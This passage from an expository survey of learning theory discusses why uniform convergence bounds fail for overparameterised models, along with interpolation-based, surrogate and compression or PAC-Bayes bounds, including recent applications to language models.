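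Excluding the bad samples does not work. A uniform bound may fail on a set of samples of probability δ, but that set must be the same for every hypothesis, and each classifier has a different bad sample. The argument also covers bounds whose value depends on the hypothesis, such as those based on the length of the weight vector. Here that length is about 6√m and the margin on the training sample stays near 36, so a bound proportional to length/(margin × √m) does not fall as the sample grows.

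A trained network can behave in the same way. Nagarajan and Kolter drew points in 1,000 dimensions from two spheres around the origin, of radius 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell the spheres apart. Its test error fell roughly as 1/√m as the sample size m grew from 4,096 to 65,536. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and swapped its label, which again gives a sample with the same distribution. The network got all of these points wrong. When the outer sphere had radius 2 instead, the network classified the moved points correctly, so the argument no longer applied.

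They conjecture that SGD on large networks generally finds a boundary that is simple at a large scale, which keeps the test error low, but has tiny fluctuations around the training points, which make uniform convergence fail.

### Why this does not conflict with the results on learnability

Linear classifiers on a million coordinates have VC dimension one million, so uniform convergence holds for them under every distribution once the sample is much larger than a million. The construction does not contradict the fundamental theorem, because it uses samples much smaller than the dimension and changes the problem as the sample size m grows.

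It also does not follow from the earlier problems that are learnable without uniform convergence, because those concern the whole class H rather than the few hypotheses that one rule returns under one distribution. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore describe their results as neither implying nor contradicting the earlier ones.

### Errors in the harmless direction

The classifier that breaks the bound looks much worse on S′ than it really is. A learner does not need to guard against this, as Vapnik argued when he required only one-sided convergence, and Nagarajan and Kolter say that their result does not apply to one-sided bounds. They defend the result by arguing that existing techniques in practice bound both sides. They show this even for PAC-Bayes bounds, which researchers usually state as one-sided. In the linear example, the two standard ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound for a randomised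 classifier into one for a fixed classifier give bounds of at least about 0.22 and nearly 1.

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, point out that a one-sided bound can never fail in this way. When the rule returns a hypothesis with a risk of at most ε, that risk exceeds the empirical risk by at most ε, because empirical risk is never negative. One-sided uniform convergence over these hypotheses therefore holds whenever the rule has a low risk, but this proof assumes the low risk that uniform convergence is supposed to explain.

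Their own proposal is to consider only hypotheses that fit the training sample exactly, which they call interpolating. This restriction is old and already appears in the two-strip argument for thresholds. The new step was to apply it to problems where no hypothesis has zero risk because the labels are noisy.

The setting is regression with the squared loss. The label is a weighted sum of a few signal features plus noise of variance σ², so the lowest possible risk is σ². The input also has a huge number of junk features, each tiny and unrelated to the label. Their squares add up to about λ. The learning rule returns the shortest weight vector that fits every training label exactly.

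The rule works because it can use the junk features to fit the label noise. The junk in a new example is nearly at right angles to the junk in the sample, so fitting the noise hardly affects new predictions. On the signal features, the rule behaves like least squares with a penalty of λ times the squared length of the weights. If λ grows more slowly than m, the risk approaches σ², even though the training error is 0.

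Two-sided uniform convergence fails here too. The largest difference between risk and empirical risk over all weight vectors no longer than the one returned goes to infinity. Even if we consider only the vectors that the rule typically returns, the largest difference is at least 3σ² in the limit. For example, if there is no signal, the labels are pure noise. Training on the sample with the signs of its junk features flipped then gives a vector that predicts the exact opposite of every label in the original sample. Its errors there are twice the labels, so its empirical risk is 4σ², while its risk is σ², a difference of 3σ².

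By contrast, Zhou and colleagues calculate the largest risk among interpolating vectors exactly. If the vectors may be up to α times as long as the shortest one, the largest risk approaches α²σ². This is the lowest possible risk for α = 1, and 21% higher for α = 1.1. The result also covers vectors that are only approximately the shortest, which is useful because optimisers seldom find the exact one. The gap may still be large for a short vector that does not interpolate the sample, or for an interpolating vector that is not short.

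Constants matter in this argument, which is unusual in learning theory. The conjectured general bound for interpolating vectors of length at most B is

largest risk ≈ B² · E‖x‖² / m

where E‖x‖² is the average squared length of an input. Take 10,000 examples, σ² = 1, λ = 100 and one signal feature of variance 1 with a true weight of 1. The shortest interpolating vector then has a squared length of about 101, and E‖x‖² is 101, so the bound is about 1.02. A bound twice as large would not show that the risk approaches 1, and the earlier proof for general data had a factor of up to 200,000·(ln m)³.

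*Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (Koehler, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves the bound, with a leading factor that goes to 1, for all linear regression problems with Gaussian inputs. The theorem covers any compact class and replaces B²·E‖x‖² with the square of the class's Gaussian width, which is the average, over random Gaussian vectors, of the largest inner product between the vector and a member of the class. For balls, the theorem recovers the conditions for the shortest interpolating vector to be consistent, which Bartlett and colleagues had found without uniform convergence. It also gives new consistency results for the interpolating vector with the smallest sum of absolute weights. The proof depends on Gaussian inputs. Koehler and colleagues see no reason why the bound should not hold much more widely, but they leave that question open.

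*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (2021) studies networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. It describes a regime in which the standard uniform convergence bound grows without limit, while the bound over interpolating hypotheses stays within a constant of the true risk.

A uniform convergence bound restricted to interpolating hypotheses cannot explain every rule's success. In Burla and Livni's convex problem, a successful rule often has to avoid the lowest training error, so the bound does not cover the hypothesis it outputs.

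### Explaining a nearby hypothesis instead

If we delete the noise weights from the linear classifier of Nagarajan and Kolter, we get a classifier with only a few weights and no errors, and uniform convergence explains it easily. They mention this and object that it leaves the success of the original classifier unexplained. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, build their reply on such replacements, which they call surrogates. For any surrogate Q of the hypothesis ĥ that the rule returned,

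F(ĥ) − F_S(ĥ) = [F(ĥ) − F(Q)] + [F(Q) − F_S(Q)] + [F_S(Q) − F_S(ĥ)]

Uniform convergence only has to bound the middle term. In the linear example, the last term is 0 because both classifiers fit the sample. The first term is the probability that the noise weights spoil a prediction, which is about 0.00004 by direct calculation.

For regression, Negrea and colleagues' surrogate is the shortest weight vector that fits the training labels with the noise removed. Nobody could compute it in practice, but only the proof uses it. They show that uniform convergence holds for these surrogates under the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues, whose original proof they interpret as implicitly a surrogate argument. Koehler and colleagues object that this approach does not identify low norm as the reason for success and gives no predictions about other short interpolating vectors.

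When there is no label noise to remove, a surrogate can discard part of the sample instead. Suppose the inputs are random 40-bit strings, and the true rule gives opposite strings (those that differ in every bit) opposite labels. After 1,000 examples, a classifier mislabels the opposites of its training strings and labels every other string correctly. Its risk is below one in a billion. But the sample made of the opposite strings is as likely as the original, and the classifier gets every string in it wrong, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

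The surrogate replaces the first 20 bits of every training string with new coin tosses each time it makes a prediction. The risk stays the same on average, but the error on the opposite strings drops from 100% to about one in a million, because the surrogate no longer uses the exact training strings. Uniform convergence then holds for the surrogates, and the theorem of Negrea and colleagues bounds the average gap of the original classifier by about 0.7%.

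Negrea and colleagues also warn that such an argument can become empty. If we replace all 40 bits, the surrogate no longer depends on the sample. Its class then has one member, so uniform convergence is trivial, and all that remains of the explanation is that the rule's risk is low on average. The surrogate has to keep enough of the sample for the bound to be informative. Even then, they acknowledge, uniform convergence explains only part of the result.

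### What a bound can depend on

Bounds for networks usually depend on the trained network and the sample, so they can be calculated without knowing D. Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, prove a limit on such bounds for the shortest interpolating vector. Their result covers any valid bound that depends only on the vector returned, the number of examples and the permitted failure probability, and that satisfies a mild condition on how it changes with the sample size. For some natural distributions, the bound stays above a constant while the excess risk goes to zero. Koehler and colleagues reply that the result does not apply to their own bound because theirs also uses the training error.

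Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, allow the bound to depend on the whole sample as well. Their title answers an earlier paper by Yiding Jiang and colleagues, who had tested more than a dozen published bounds on networks and found none that was tight throughout. Gastpar and colleagues ask whether any bound of the form

F(h) ≤ F_S(h) + C(h, S)

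can be close to the truth for every rule and every distribution in an overparameterised setting, which they define as one where no rule can learn from the number of examples available. They prove that none can.

The coin-tossing proof shows why. Suppose we draw 1,000 examples from 2,000 shattered points labelled by coin tosses, and C gives a valid bound. One possible rule returns, among all hypotheses that fit the sample, one with the smallest C. Like any rule, it has an expected risk of at least 0.30, so the C of the hypothesis it returns must average at least 0.30. The true labelling also fits the sample, so its C is at least as large. Another rule that happens to return the true labelling therefore has a risk of 0 but a bound that averages at least 0.30.

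In the quantitative version, if a class has VC dimension d and the sample has at most d/2 examples, any estimate of the risk from h and S can be wrong by about 1/8 or more. The estimate fails for at least 49% of the combinations of rule and distribution. The theorem does not cover held-out sets, which still measure the risk well. But Gastpar and colleagues note that a held-out set measures the error after the fact and does not explain why the rule succeeded.

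A bound may also take the rule itself into account. For a rule that always returns the same hypothesis, the training error is then an excellent estimate of the risk. But the theorem shows that a rule that learns certain sufficiently rich families of functions cannot have a bound that is tight under every distribution. The main example is the parity functions, each of which indicates whether the number of ones among a fixed subset of the input bits is odd. If a rule learns a suitable subset of the parities from a small sample, no estimate of its risk is always within ¼ of the true value.

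Many parities fit a small sample, and a rule that learns must favour some of them. If the true parity is the one the rule favours, the rule's output has risk 0. If it is another parity that fits the same sample, the risk is ½, because two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. The estimate is computed from the same sample and rule in both cases, so it must be wrong by at least ¼ in one of them. With linear functions and 11 labels, two different functions disagree on 10/11 of the inputs, which gives about 0.45.

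Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable which published bounds the theorem covers. They recommend looking for bounds that apply to a particular combination of rule and distribution. A bound that is tight for trained networks therefore needs an assumption about the data, such as that training on it produces networks that are simple in some specified way.

### Short descriptions of large models

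Compression bounds make that kind of assumption. They work like structural risk minimisation, except that each hypothesis, instead of each class, gets a weight P(h) before the learner sees the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis then satisfies

F(h) ≤ F_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

If the weight P(h) halves with every bit in the description of h, then ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69 times the number of bits. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) emphasises that the bound holds no matter how the rule chose h. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this bound to randomised classifiers and replace ln(1/P(h)) with a measure of how far the final distribution over hypotheses has moved from P.

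A network with four million weights of 32 bits each has a margin of about 27 with 60,000 examples, which is useless. To reduce the margin to 0.5, we would have to describe the network in about 43,000 bits, or one bit for every 90 weights. Whether that is possible depends on the data. A network that fits 60,000 random yes/no labels encodes all of them, so its description needs about 60,000 bits and the margin is at least 0.59. A large margin is correct in this case, since the risk is one half. A network that fits real labels may have a much shorter description. Unlike a bound on the whole class, a compression bound can therefore separate the two cases in the experiment of Zhang and colleagues.

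In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy calculated the first widely noted bounds of this type that were below 1 for networks with many more parameters than examples. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson argued that such bounds already explain the behaviour that makes networks seem special, including their ability to fit noise and still predict well. In his view, the hypothesis class can be arbitrarily flexible, as long as the learner has a soft preference for simple hypotheses that fit the data.

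Recent work applies these bounds to language models, which predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The easiest case is a prompt, the instruction a user gives to a model whose weights stay fixed. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) notes that there are so many possible prompts that bounds with an uninformative prior P are often useless for small samples. For example, a 50-token prompt from a vocabulary of 100,000 has a margin of about 0.54 with 1,000 examples if P gives all prompts equal weight. If P favours ordinary wording and gives the prompt a weight of e^(−100), the margin falls to about 0.23.

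When a model is trained further after pre-training, the prior can be built around the pre-trained model. The 2026 work on verifiable rewards, a kind of training in which a program checks the model's answers, describes only the change in the weights. Anyone with the pre-trained model can rebuild the final one from that change, so the bound gets tighter the more a developer can compress the change.

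Bounds for whole language models have also improved. *Requential Coding* (2026) compresses models using training data that models generate themselves, and turns the compressed size into a PAC-Bayes bound. Among models of different sizes trained once through the same two billion tokens, both the bounds and the test loss improve with size. The earlier approach, storing trained weights in fewer bits, gives competitive bounds only for small models trained for unusually long. In November 2026 *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* extended PAC-Bayes guarantees to language models that act as judges.

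Ebtekar and colleagues are less convinced than Wilson. They accept that a soft preference over a universal class prevents underfitting, but say it prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem. They list five negative and six positive results on whether bounds on the gap apply to practical networks, and conclude that this "remains unclear after much investigation". One reason is that many of the successful bounds hold for a compressed or randomised version of a network. *Requential Coding*, for instance, compares its bounds with normally trained models, but its compressed models are students trained to imitate those models. Extending such a guarantee to the original network still requires showing that both networks make nearly the same predictions on fresh data.
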